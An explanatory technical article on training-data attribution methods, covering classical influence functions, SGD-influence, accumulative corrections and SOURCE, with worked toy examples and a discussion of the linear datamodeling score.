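# Training-data attribution that accounts for training dynamics and data order

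## Tracing a model's behavior to its training data

Training-data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behavior depends on the examples in its training set. An attribution method takes an output of a trained model, such as the probability a language model gives to a sentence, and scores every training example on its contribution to that output. Researchers use the scores to find mislabeled examples, explain odd predictions and choose better training data. Attackers can also use them to work out which planted examples would do the most damage.

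An example's "contribution" usually means how differently the model would have behaved without it. Deleting the example and retraining would measure this directly, but doing so for each of a million examples would take too much compute. Most of the field therefore tries to predict the result of retraining without doing it. The classical approach uses only the finished model. Another family of methods, which dates from 2019, tracks the training run itself, because an example's effect on the final model can depend on when it was used in training and on what came afterwards.

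### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on an example z. For a language model, it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes small steps in the opposite direction.

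Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes those steps on a few examples at a time. At step k the algorithm draws a batch of examples, averages their gradients and updates the parameters:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · (average of ∇L(z, θₖ) over the batch)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and most training recipes vary it over the run. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … is the training trajectory, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point along it. An occurrence is one appearance of an example in a batch.

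The update uses gradients that are all computed at the current parameters θₖ, which depend on all the earlier batches. The same example therefore changes the network differently at step 10 and at step 10,000. The initial parameters and the batch order are also random, so two runs on identical data generally produce different networks.

Language models usually train with a more elaborate rule. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

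m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ gives each parameter its own step size. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which changes how Adam handles weight decay, the practice of shrinking all parameters slightly toward zero at every step. Common implementations of Adam had added the shrinkage to the gradient, so dividing by √v̂ weakened the shrinkage for parameters with large gradients. AdamW subtracts it separately, as a term ηλθ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for large language models.

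The running averages matter for attribution because they retain information about past gradients. At Kingma and Ba's default of β₂ = 0.999, a squared gradient still has about 37 percent of its initial weight in v a thousand steps later. Deleting one example therefore changes the size of later steps on other examples. A full description of the trajectory under Adam has to include m and v along with θ.

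### What "removing an example" can mean

The query is the output under study, usually the loss on one held-out example. The removal effect of a training example is the loss after removing that example minus the loss before. If the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the removal effect is +0.03 and the example was helping. A negative removal effect means the example was doing harm. Sign conventions vary between papers. The central quantity in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) is the effect of giving an example more weight, which has the opposite sign. Multiplying it by −1/N, where N is the number of training examples, converts it to a removal effect.

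Removing an example can mean several things. In leave-one-out retraining, the experimenter deletes the example from the dataset, so it no longer appears in any epoch, and trains the model again.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study the narrower question of how removing an example from one batch at one step changes the model, while the starting point and every other batch stay the same. An example used in ten epochs has ten such effects, which can differ.

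The experimenter can also leave out a large random part of the data, say half, and test how well the individual scores together predict the outcome. This makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise, because removing a single example among thousands usually changes the model very little, and the difference between two random seeds can easily be larger. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that agreement with retraining fell sharply for every method they tested when only one example was missing. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead remove the noise by fixing the seed and the batch order, and so study how the data affects a specific trained model.

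### The classical influence function

Suppose that training has found parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over N examples. At a minimum the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Take away one example z and they no longer do: an imbalance of −(1/N)∇L(z, θ̂) remains, and the parameters have to move until the gradients balance again. How far they move depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change, which is exactly what the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, records. Solving for the shift gives

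shift in θ̂ ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

and multiplying by the gradient of the query q gives the influence-function estimate of the removal effect:

removal effect ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A training example scores high if its gradient aligns with the query's. Directions in which the loss is nearly flat get more weight, because the same gradient shifts the parameters further along them.

As a simple example of the formula, suppose the data are 100 numbers with mean 3, the model is a single parameter θ, and the loss is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 3, and H is 1. If an example with x = 6 is removed, its gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so the predicted shift in θ is −0.03. The true new mean is 2.9697, a shift of −0.0303. For a query at x = 2, whose gradient is 1, the predicted change in loss is −0.03 and the true change is −0.0298. The formula thus correctly predicts, without recomputing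 the mean, that removing the example lowers the loss on the query. The small error comes from treating the deletion of an example as an infinitesimal change in its weight.

A neural network's Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it directly is infeasible. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that never form the matrix, and later work uses structured approximations such as EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). On logistic regression for handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining.

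### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that there is only one minimum, that training has reached it, and that the order of the examples doesn't affect where training ends. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters, trained to convergence, meets all three conditions, but modern networks generally don't.

A large network has many minima, and which one it ends up near depends on the starting point and the path. The influence function describes a small move from the current parameters, while retraining from scratch may lead to a different minimum. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network that had not converged and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. This result is only limited reassurance, because the network had 2,616 parameters, the comparison covered the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence,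 and the retraining continued from the trained parameters instead of starting from scratch.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts and measured each across a range of networks. Most of the mismatch came from the difference between a fresh start and a continued run, from incomplete convergence, and from damping, a constant that practitioners add to the Hessian to make it invertible and that in effect keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. The errors from linearizing the problem and from solving it approximately were at least ten times smaller in most networks. The researchers interpret influence functions as fairly accurate estimates of roughly how the model would change if it had to unlearn the example while keeping its predictions close to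 what they were. This is a reasonable case for using them to find mislabeled data, but they are little help in predicting what a different training run would have produced.

The formula assumes that the gradients cancel at the final parameters, which they do not if training stops early. H⁻¹ is also very large in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so the formula can predict a shift that a short run would not have had time to make.

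The formula assumes that the order of the training data doesn't matter, and this limitation is evident in one-epoch training, which is common for large language models. Wang and colleagues point out that because the formula uses only the final parameters, it always gives two copies of an example the same influence score, even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other just before the end.

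The formula fits training in stages even less well. When a developer trains a model on one dataset and then another, as in pretraining followed by fine-tuning, the usual workaround is to apply the formula to the two datasets combined. This treats the final parameters as optimal for both, although the second stage often undoes part of what the model learned in the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the successive training updates, makes none of these assumptions but requires the training trajectory.

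### Scoring attributions against retraining

To compare methods at all, researchers need a common test. The usual one is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. For a single query it works as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half of the data.
2. Train a fresh model on each subset, preferably several times with different seeds, and average the query's loss over the seeds.
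3. Predict the loss for each subset from the attribution scores alone, by taking the loss of the full model and adding the removal effects of all the examples left out. (Park and colleagues add up the scores of the examples kept. The total over all examples is fixed, so the ranking comes out the same once the signs agree.)
4. Rank the subsets by predicted loss and by actual loss, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

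The LDS of a method is the average over many queries. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.

Take four training examples with estimated removal effects of +0.04 (A), +0.01 (B), −0.02 (C) and +0.03 (D), and a full model whose loss on the query is 0.50. Retraining on four subsets of two examples might, with invented numbers, turn out like this:

| Kept | Left out | Predicted loss | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
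|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | B, C | 0.49 | 1 | 0.58 | 2 |
| A, B | C, D | 0.51 | 2 | 0.55 | 1 |
| C, D | A, B | 0.55 | 3 | 0.71 | 3 |
| B, C | A, D | 0.57 | 4 | 0.90 | 4 |

Two subsets are off by one rank each, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The score is high even though every predicted loss is too low, one of them by 0.33, and the method predicted an improvement for the subset A, D, where the loss rose. Multiplying all four removal effects by a hundred would leave the score at 0.8, because the LDS measures only the order of the predictions and not their size. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two earlier methods to match the spread of the true losses before plotting them against those losses.

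Adding up scores also hides joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the outcome is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. The groups are symmetric, so they all get the same score and every pair gets the same prediction, even though groups 1 and 3 together yield 1 and groups 1 and 2 together yield 0. The standard test also cannot show whether a method correctly estimates the effect of a single occurrence of an example, because it deletes examples from the whole run.

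The test also takes a lot of compute. For one image-classification task, Bae, Lin and colleagues trained on 100 subsets with 20 seeds each, or 2,000 models. With fewer seeds, leftover noise in the retrained losses pulls the score toward zero, even for a perfect method. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) showed that with R seeds per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate a median λ of 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled photographs, and of 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. At the usual five seeds, a perfect predictor of average behavior would reach only about 0.77 on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with 0.96 on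 the GPT-2 task. An LDS of 0.5 can therefore reflect quite different accuracy on different tasks. Vary and colleagues show that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it, but most published scores lack this correction.

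## Retracing the steps of SGD: SGD-influence

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined influence in terms of the SGD run, which removed the classical formula's need for a converged model. They wanted to help people without expert knowledge of a dataset find the examples worth deleting from it.

### The run that skips an example

The SGD-influence of a training example z is the difference between the parameters of a counterfactual run that skips z and those of the real run, counterfactual minus real. The counterfactual run uses the same initial parameters, batches, batch order and learning rates, but leaves out z wherever it occurs. Each update still divides by the original batch size, so the other examples in the batch keep their original weight.

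This gap exists at every step of training, whether or not the model is near a minimum. It is specific to one run with a fixed seed and batch order, whereas the linear datamodeling score usually measures an average over many runs. Computing it exactly takes one extra run per training example, so Hara and colleagues looked for an estimate that needs only the original run.

### Following the gap forward

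Suppose z occurs once, at step s, in a batch of B examples. Before that step the two runs are identical. At step s the real run moves by −(ηₛ/B)∇L(z, θₛ) on account of z and the counterfactual run does not, which leaves a gap δ of exactly

δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/B) ∇L(z, θₛ)

From then on both runs use the same batches, but they compute their gradients at slightly different parameters. If Hₖ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step k, the two gradients differ by about Hₖδₖ. Subtracting one update from the other gives

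δₖ₊₁ ≈ δₖ − ηₖHₖδₖ = (I − ηₖHₖ)δₖ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Applying this at every remaining step of a run of m steps, and multiplying by the gradient of the query q at the end, gives the estimate:

removal effect ≈ (ηₛ/B) · ∇L(q, θₘ)ᵀ (I − ηₘ₋₁Hₘ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₛ)

The term on the right is the example's gradient at the step when SGD used it. The factor ηₛ/B scales this gradient to the size of the example's contribution to the parameter update, so the same gradient changes the parameters more when the learning rate is high.

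The product describes how later training changed that push. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, each later step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 2, the factor is 0.8, so about 1 percent of the gap remains after twenty steps. Along a flat direction, the factor is close to 1 and the gap lasts until the end of training. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the factor exceeds 1 and the gap grows. The query's gradient then picks out the part of the remaining gap that affects the output under study.

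### A run with two examples

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and trains with a learning rate of 0.5 and the loss ½(θ − z)², where z is the current training number. The training set contains 2 and 6, and the model sees each once, in batches of one. Every step moves θ halfway to the current number.

| Order of use | End of the run | End if the run skips the 2 | Actual shift | Classical prediction |
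|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 6, then 2 | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 | +1 |

In the first order, the loss on the 2 has gradient −2 at θ = 0, and one later step multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the product formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. In the other order, the gradient at θ = 3 is 1 and no steps follow, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1 = +0.5. Both results are exact because the gradient of this loss is linear in θ, so the Hessian fully describes how it changes.

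The classical formula uses the optimum, θ̂ = 4, where the loss gradient for the data point 2 is 2 and the Hessian is 1. It predicts ½ × 2 = +1 for both orders. Evaluating the formula at the parameters where training stopped changes the predictions to +0.75 and +0.25, but the first still has the wrong sign.

The order also determines whether the example helps. For a query at x = 5, skipping an early 2 raises the loss from 1.125 to 2, a removal effect of +0.875, because the 2 had moved the parameter up from 0 toward 5. Skipping a late 2 lowers the loss from 3.125 to 2, a removal effect of −1.125, because the 2 had moved the parameter back down from 3. The estimates are +0.75 and −1.25, slightly off because multiplying by the query's gradient treats the query's loss as linear.

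If training ran to convergence, deleting the 2 would move the optimum from 4 to 6, so the classical formula gets the direction right for a converged model. It does not estimate the effect of deleting the 2 in this short run. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from this kind of difference in what they estimate, not from approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained logistic regression on small pictures of clothing to its unique optimum, where they could compute each version of influence accurately. The ranking of training examples by the effect of a single gradient step was close to the ranking from five unrolled steps but almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse Hessian. Since the rankings can differ this much even for a convex model at its optimum, a comparison between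 SGD-influence and the classical formula depends heavily on which kind of retraining is used as the ground truth.

### One backward pass for all examples

Carrying a separate gap forward for each of 50,000 examples would cost about as much as retraining 50,000 times. Hara and colleagues avoid this by reading the product from the other end. The query's gradient is the same for every example, so it can travel backward through the run and meet each example at the step that used it:

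1. During training, save the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples in the batch at every step.
2. After training, set a vector u to the query's gradient at the final parameters.
3. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, add (η/B) · uᵀ∇L(z, θ) to the example's score, using the saved parameters.
4. Replace u with u − ηHu, where H is the Hessian of that batch at the saved parameters, and return to line 3 until no steps remain.

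For the run that uses 2 and then 6, with the query at 5, u starts at −1.5. The 6 has gradient −5 at θ = 1, so its score is 0.5 × (−1.5) × (−5) = 3.75. Then u shrinks to −0.75, and the 2's score is 0.5 × (−0.75) × (−2) = 0.75, as before.

Line 4 needs only the product Hu, not the full Hessian. This product is the gradient of uᵀ∇L(batch, θ) with u held constant, and standard software computes it in a few lines. The backward pass takes time proportional to the number of steps times the batch size times the time to compute one gradient, so it takes a constant multiple of the training time, however many examples are scored. Each new query needs its own pass, though Wang and colleagues later devised a recursion that avoids this and takes less computation. To find examples that harm the model in general, Hara and colleagues used the average gradient over a validation set as a single query.

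Storage is the larger obstacle. A billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 10,000 steps would fill 40 terabytes. The derivation also assumes plain SGD. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, identify this assumption as a major source of error for models trained with AdamW.

### How closely the estimates matched

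Hara and colleagues proved bounds on the error of their estimate, but the bounds are too loose to offer much reassurance, so the case for the method rests on experiments. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction, the bound is larger than the largest influence possible under the same assumptions, so an estimator that returned zero for every example would also satisfy it. For non-convex losses, the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

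They ran these on three small classification problems: census records (the Adult dataset), posts from two newsgroups about computer hardware, and handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST. Each training set had 200 examples, few enough to run the counterfactual SGD for each. The models were logistic regression and a network with two layers of eight units. They repeated everything on 100 random draws of the data.

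They measured agreement in two ways. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of examples that the estimates put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. The Jaccard index compares the 20 truly most influential examples, ten helpful and ten harmful, with the 20 that the method picked. It is the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Model and data | Tau, SGD-influence | Tau, classical | Jaccard, SGD-influence | Jaccard, classical |
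|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression, newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Network, Adult | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Network, newsgroups | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Network, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence scored best in every row. It was nearly right on logistic regression but much less accurate on the networks. A tau of 0.45 means about 72 percent of pairs were in the right order, and a Jaccard index of 0.25 means the two lists of 20 shared eight examples. These networks trained for only 100 steps, so the errors had little time to accumulate.

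The comparison also favors SGD-influence by design. The ground truth was the outcome of the counterfactual SGD run, which SGD-influence approximates and the classical formula does not. The researchers also calculated the true effect on the validation loss by multiplying the true parameter gap by the same query gradient that the estimate uses, so the test leaves out any error from approximating the loss as linear.

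### Deleting harmful images

The data-cleansing experiments are closer to practical use. Hara and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 50,000 MNIST digits and on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, for 20 epochs with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.05. They used 10,000 other images for validation, scored every training image, deleted the most harmful ones, retrained, and measured the error on separate test images. They repeated this on 30 random splits of the data and compared the method with the classical formula, two outlier detectors and random deletion.

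Deleting the 10 to 1,000 images that SGD-influence picked on MNIST, or the 10 to 100 it picked on CIFAR-10, significantly reduced test error in the statistical sense. Deleting 100 images reduced the error in 25 of the 30 splits on MNIST and 26 of the 30 on CIFAR-10. The classical formula produced smaller but still significant improvements, while the outlier detectors and random deletion produced none. One detector tended to pick photographs with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which did not harm the model, whereas SGD-influence picked images with confusing shapes.

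A shortened version of the algorithm, which retraces only the last epoch and so stores only that epoch's parameters, did about as well as the full one. Hara and colleagues conclude that retracing one epoch is enough in practice. That may be true for data cleansing, but their main comparison is weak evidence for it, because retraining left out the deleted images only in the last of the 20 epochs, which is exactly the change the shortened version estimates. An appendix adds runs that omitted the images from all 20 epochs.

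Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021), in *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, cut the storage further. They also retrace one epoch, but they save only the final parameters and use them in place of each step's own parameters. They reason that the model changes little during the last epoch. On MNIST with batches of 32, saving the parameters at every step would have taken 38.64 gigabytes for all 20 epochs, and took 1.932 gigabytes for one. The final parameters alone took 1.236 megabytes, which is 1,563 times less than for one epoch because an epoch has 1,563 steps. Over ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, deleting the images that this variant flagged improved accuracy about as much as deleting those flagged by the one-epoch version.

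This saving discards most of the information about timing. With fixed parameters, an example has the same gradient whenever it occurs, and its position in the epoch matters only through the number of later steps. In the run that uses 2 and then 6, the variant would take the gradient of the 2 at the final θ = 3.5 and predict a shift of +0.375, but the true shift is −0.5. The parameters move far in the two steps of that toy run but not late in a network's training, which is presumably why the shortcut worked for cleansing. Suzuki and colleagues did not check the individual scores against counterfactual runs.

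### Examples that return every epoch

The product formula above covers an example that occurs once. For a run of several epochs, Hara and colleagues apply it to each occurrence separately and add the results. Each term estimates the effect of skipping one occurrence while the run still uses all the others. But removing an example from the dataset skips all its occurrences, and the effect of that is generally not the sum of the separate effects.

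The two-number model shows the difference if it trains for two epochs, on 2, 6, 2 and 6:

| Occurrences of the 2 that the run skips | End of the run | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.375 | |
| First only | 4.25 | −0.125 |
| Second only | 4.75 | +0.375 |
| Both | 4.5 | +0.125 |

The product formula gets both separate shifts exactly right. Their sum is +0.25, twice the true effect of skipping both.

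The formula goes wrong at the third step, when the 2 comes up again. It multiplies the gap left by the first omission by 1 − 0.5, as if both runs moved halfway toward 2. But the run that skips the 2 both times doesn't take this step, so that gap is not halved.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, correct this by carrying a single gap through the whole run. At a step whose batch contains z, their update is

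δₖ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₖHₖ + (ηₖ/B)∇²L(z, θₖ)) δₖ + (ηₖ/B)∇L(z, θₖ)

The last term is the new push that is absent from the counterfactual run. The added Hessian, ∇²L(z, θₖ), removes the example's contribution from the batch Hessian, because the counterfactual run doesn't use the example at that step. In the two-number model, the factor at the third step becomes 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the estimate is the correct +0.125. In a batch of 64, the added Hessian term is a small part of the update, but it recurs in every epoch.

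Shi and colleagues tested the correction on the same three problems, with 400 training examples and 20 seeds. For the small networks on clean data, Kendall's tau rose only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.42 on Adult, from 0.22 to 0.26 on the newsgroups and from 0.40 to 0.41 on MNIST, with standard deviations of 0.13 or more. The correction helped more as training went on. In a 40-epoch run of logistic regression on the newsgroups, it reduced the typical error by 1 percent at epoch 2 and by 86 percent at epoch 38. For a network, the overlap between the true and estimated top tenth of examples started at 0.82 and fell below 0.7 without the correction, but stayed above 0.8 with it. These are the most pronounced results from a range of batch sizes and learning rates, so they probably show the correction at its best.

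The same researchers also tested TracIn, a simpler method from 2020 that leaves out the product entirely. It compares the gradients of the example and the query during training but does not propagate the example's effect through later steps. On MNIST, its tau against retraining was 0.82 after 4 epochs and −0.15 after 32. The embedding method of Wang and colleagues, which does propagate the effect, scored 0.78 after 4 epochs and 0.67 after 32, or 0.70 with the correction for repeated occurrences. Ignoring later steps therefore has little effect on the ranking over a short run, but can make it worse than chance over a long one.

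The improvement in data cleansing was modest. Deleting the ten MNIST images that the corrected method ranked as most harmful reduced test error from about 0.875 to 0.72 percent. On CIFAR-10, the lowest error was 15.5 percent, against about 15.8 percent for the uncorrected method. Shi and colleagues describe this as a 30 percent improvement, referring to the size of the reduction. The error rate itself was only about 2 percent lower in relative terms, averaged over five seeds.

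The correction also requires much more computation. The extra Hessian depends on the example under study, so propagating a single vector u backward no longer works for all examples. Each example's gap must instead be propagated forward separately, which Shi and colleagues say raises the number of Hessian-vector products per step from one to the number of training examples. They reduce the resources needed by working only on influential layers such as the last one, by applying the correction at random half of the time, or by saving only some of the checkpoints and interpolating between them. They concede that the resources required still limit the method's use on very large datasets.

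## Dividing training into segments: SOURCE

SGD-influence requires storing the parameters from every training step. In 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed an approximation that avoids this, called SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation). It divides the training run into a few segments and summarizes each one by an average gradient and an average Hessian, estimated from a handful of checkpoints.

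### From steps to segments

Unlike SGD-influence, SOURCE estimates the average effect of removing an example over all the batch orders that SGD might have drawn from the same starting point. If each batch is a random draw of B examples out of N, an example z appears B/N times per step on average. Omitting z from a batch shifts the parameters by (η/B)∇L(z, θ), so the average shift per step is (η/N)∇L(z, θ), which doesn't depend on the batch size.

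To avoid following each push through every later step, Bae and colleagues assume that training is stationary within a segment, meaning that the gradient of z has the same average g at every step and the batch Hessian has the same average H. They replace the learning rate with its mean over the segment, η. They also treat gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, so the average of a product equals the product of the averages. This last assumption ignores that neighboring steps have similar parameters and therefore similar gradients.

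Under these assumptions, every later step in the segment multiplies an earlier push by I − ηH. Over K steps, the pushes add up to a geometric series:

η[I + (I − ηH) + ⋯ + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹] g = [I − (I − ηH)ᴷ] H⁻¹g

For small learning rates, (I − ηH)ᴷ is close to the matrix exponential exp(−ηKH). Each segment then has two summaries:

S = exp(−ηKH)

r = (I − S) H⁻¹g

S determines how much of an existing gap survives the segment. The vector r, divided by N, is the new gap that omitting z creates during the segment. For a run with three segments, the estimate is

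removal effect ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(q, θₘ)ᵀ (r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁)

A gap from the first segment has to survive the second and third, so both S₂ and S₃ multiply it.

The formula retains the order of the segments but not the order of examples within them. Two examples with the same average gradients get the same score, even if one always came early in its epoch and the other late. SOURCE loses this detail because it doesn't store every step, so it is poorly suited to estimating the effect of a single occurrence of an example.

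### Steep and flat directions

The formula is easier to interpret along one eigenvector of H, a direction in which the loss has curvature h. There the matrix exponential is the number e^(−ηKh), and r is the gradient times (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h. The classical influence function multiplies the gradient by 1/h instead. The table compares the two multipliers for a segment of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so ηK = 10.

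| Curvature h | Share of an earlier gap that survives | SOURCE multiplier | Classical multiplier, 1/h | Damped multiplier, 1/(h + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.32 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.90 |

In the steep direction, training erases old pushes quickly. The gap settles at the value given by the inverse Hessian, where each new push replaces what the last step erased. In the flat direction, almost nothing decays, so the pushes add up to the learning rate times the number of steps, which is 10 here. The classical multiplier of 1,000 would apply only after a run nearly 500 times as long.

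The last column shows a simpler approximation that Bae and colleagues point out. Adding λ = 1/(ηK) to the curvature before inverting it gives roughly the same multipliers, at most 23 percent too low. This λ plays the role of the damping constant in influence functions, but it is determined by the amount of training rather than tuned by hand.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the values for several of the tasks in the original experiments. In one, a small network that classifies pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset trains on 6,144 images in batches of 64 for 20 epochs, which makes three segments of 640 steps. The learning rate is 0.03, but the optimizer uses momentum, which carries past gradients forward and here makes each one count about ten times, so the effective rate is 0.3. ηK is then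 192 and the damping is 0.0052. A second version of the task stops after three epochs and uses a lower learning rate, so ηK is 9.6 and the damping is 0.10. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the classical multiplier is 100 for both versions, while SOURCE gives 85 for a segment of the long run and 9 for a segment of the short one.

### When one long segment is enough

If the whole run is a single segment, a gap has no later segments to pass through, so SOURCE reduces to r alone, which is approximately a damped influence function. It becomes the classical formula if training lasts long enough for ηKh to be large in every direction that affects the query, and if the final gradient and Hessian are close to their averages over the run. Both conditions are reasonable for a run that spends most of its time near an optimum.

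A theorem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) supports this connection without the segment approximation. Under certain assumptions, the exact unrolled derivative of SGD converges to the influence-function prediction at the point where training settles, plus a possible component in directions where the curvature is exactly zero. This extra component is consistent with the table above, because further training never erases a push along these directions. Two runs that settle at the same point can therefore differ from the influence-function prediction in ways that depend on their history.

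### Making it affordable

SOURCE needs the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of each segment's Hessian, which are impractical to compute exactly for all but small networks. Bae and colleagues approximate them with EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately. The gradient of a layer's weights combines the layer's inputs with the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC treats these two parts as independent and stores one small matrix for each. For a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, the exact block of the Hessian has about 17 billion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 330,000. EK-FAC uses the eigenvectors of the small matrices to approximate those of the Hessian, and estimates each eigenvalue as the average squared gradient along its eigenvector. SOURCE then expresses a gradient in these directions, multiplies each component by a factor that depends on the eigenvalue, and converts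 the result back to the original coordinates.

EK-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which omits the curvature of the network's outputs and has no negative curvature for the usual losses. This keeps the exponentials from becoming very large. With ηK = 192, for example, a curvature of −0.1 would multiply an earlier gap by about 200 million. But SOURCE therefore can't represent a gap that grows during training, which the exact product can when the curvature is negative.

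The experiments used six checkpoints per run and usually three segments, with two checkpoints averaged in each. The largest model was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for 1,746 steps. At four bytes per parameter, the six checkpoints take up about 2.9 gigabytes, whereas saving the parameters at every step would take up about 840 gigabytes. Bae and colleagues knew of no case where exact unrolling had been used on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

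SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions that also use EK-FAC, because it needs curvature statistics and training gradients at each of the six checkpoints. A faster variant takes about three times as much, because it averages the parameters within each segment and then computes everything once per segment. Both versions require intermediate checkpoints, the learning rates, the number of steps and the details of the optimizer, so someone who has only a model's final weights can't use either.

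For Adam and AdamW, the derivation includes each parameter's step size but treats it as constant within a segment and unaffected by the removal. The exponential of the combined matrix is hard to compute with EK-FAC, so Bae and colleagues use a diagonal approximation of the Hessian for that computation. The language-model results therefore use a rougher version of the method than the results for small networks trained with SGD.

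### Tests on models near convergence

Bae and colleagues first tested SOURCE where stationary methods should do well. They trained small networks on two regression problems and two image datasets for 20 epochs, and the convolutional network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs. They also fine-tuned the language models BERT and GPT-2. For each task, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data, with 5 to 100 seeds per half, and computed the linear datamodeling score. For classification, they used the margin by which the model favored the correct class as the query, rather than the loss.

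They give exact scores for FashionMNIST, where they also tried some compute-heavy alternatives. The second column averages the attribution scores from ten training runs, except for TRAK, which combines models in its own way.

| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the network's internal representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
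| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Retraining 512 models on random halves of the data and directly comparing those trained with and without each example scored only 0.11. Hydra is an unrolling method that uses the parameters from every step but sets the Hessian to zero, so it ignores how later training changes the effect of an earlier update. SOURCE uses far fewer checkpoints than Hydra and scores nearly three times as high. On this task, accounting for curvature evidently mattered more than having the parameters from every step.

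SOURCE's gain over influence functions fell from 0.16 with one run to 0.08 when both methods averaged ten. A single run with SOURCE did about as well as ten with influence functions, which is useful when training takes a lot of compute. SOURCE had the highest score on every task with one run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 with ten.

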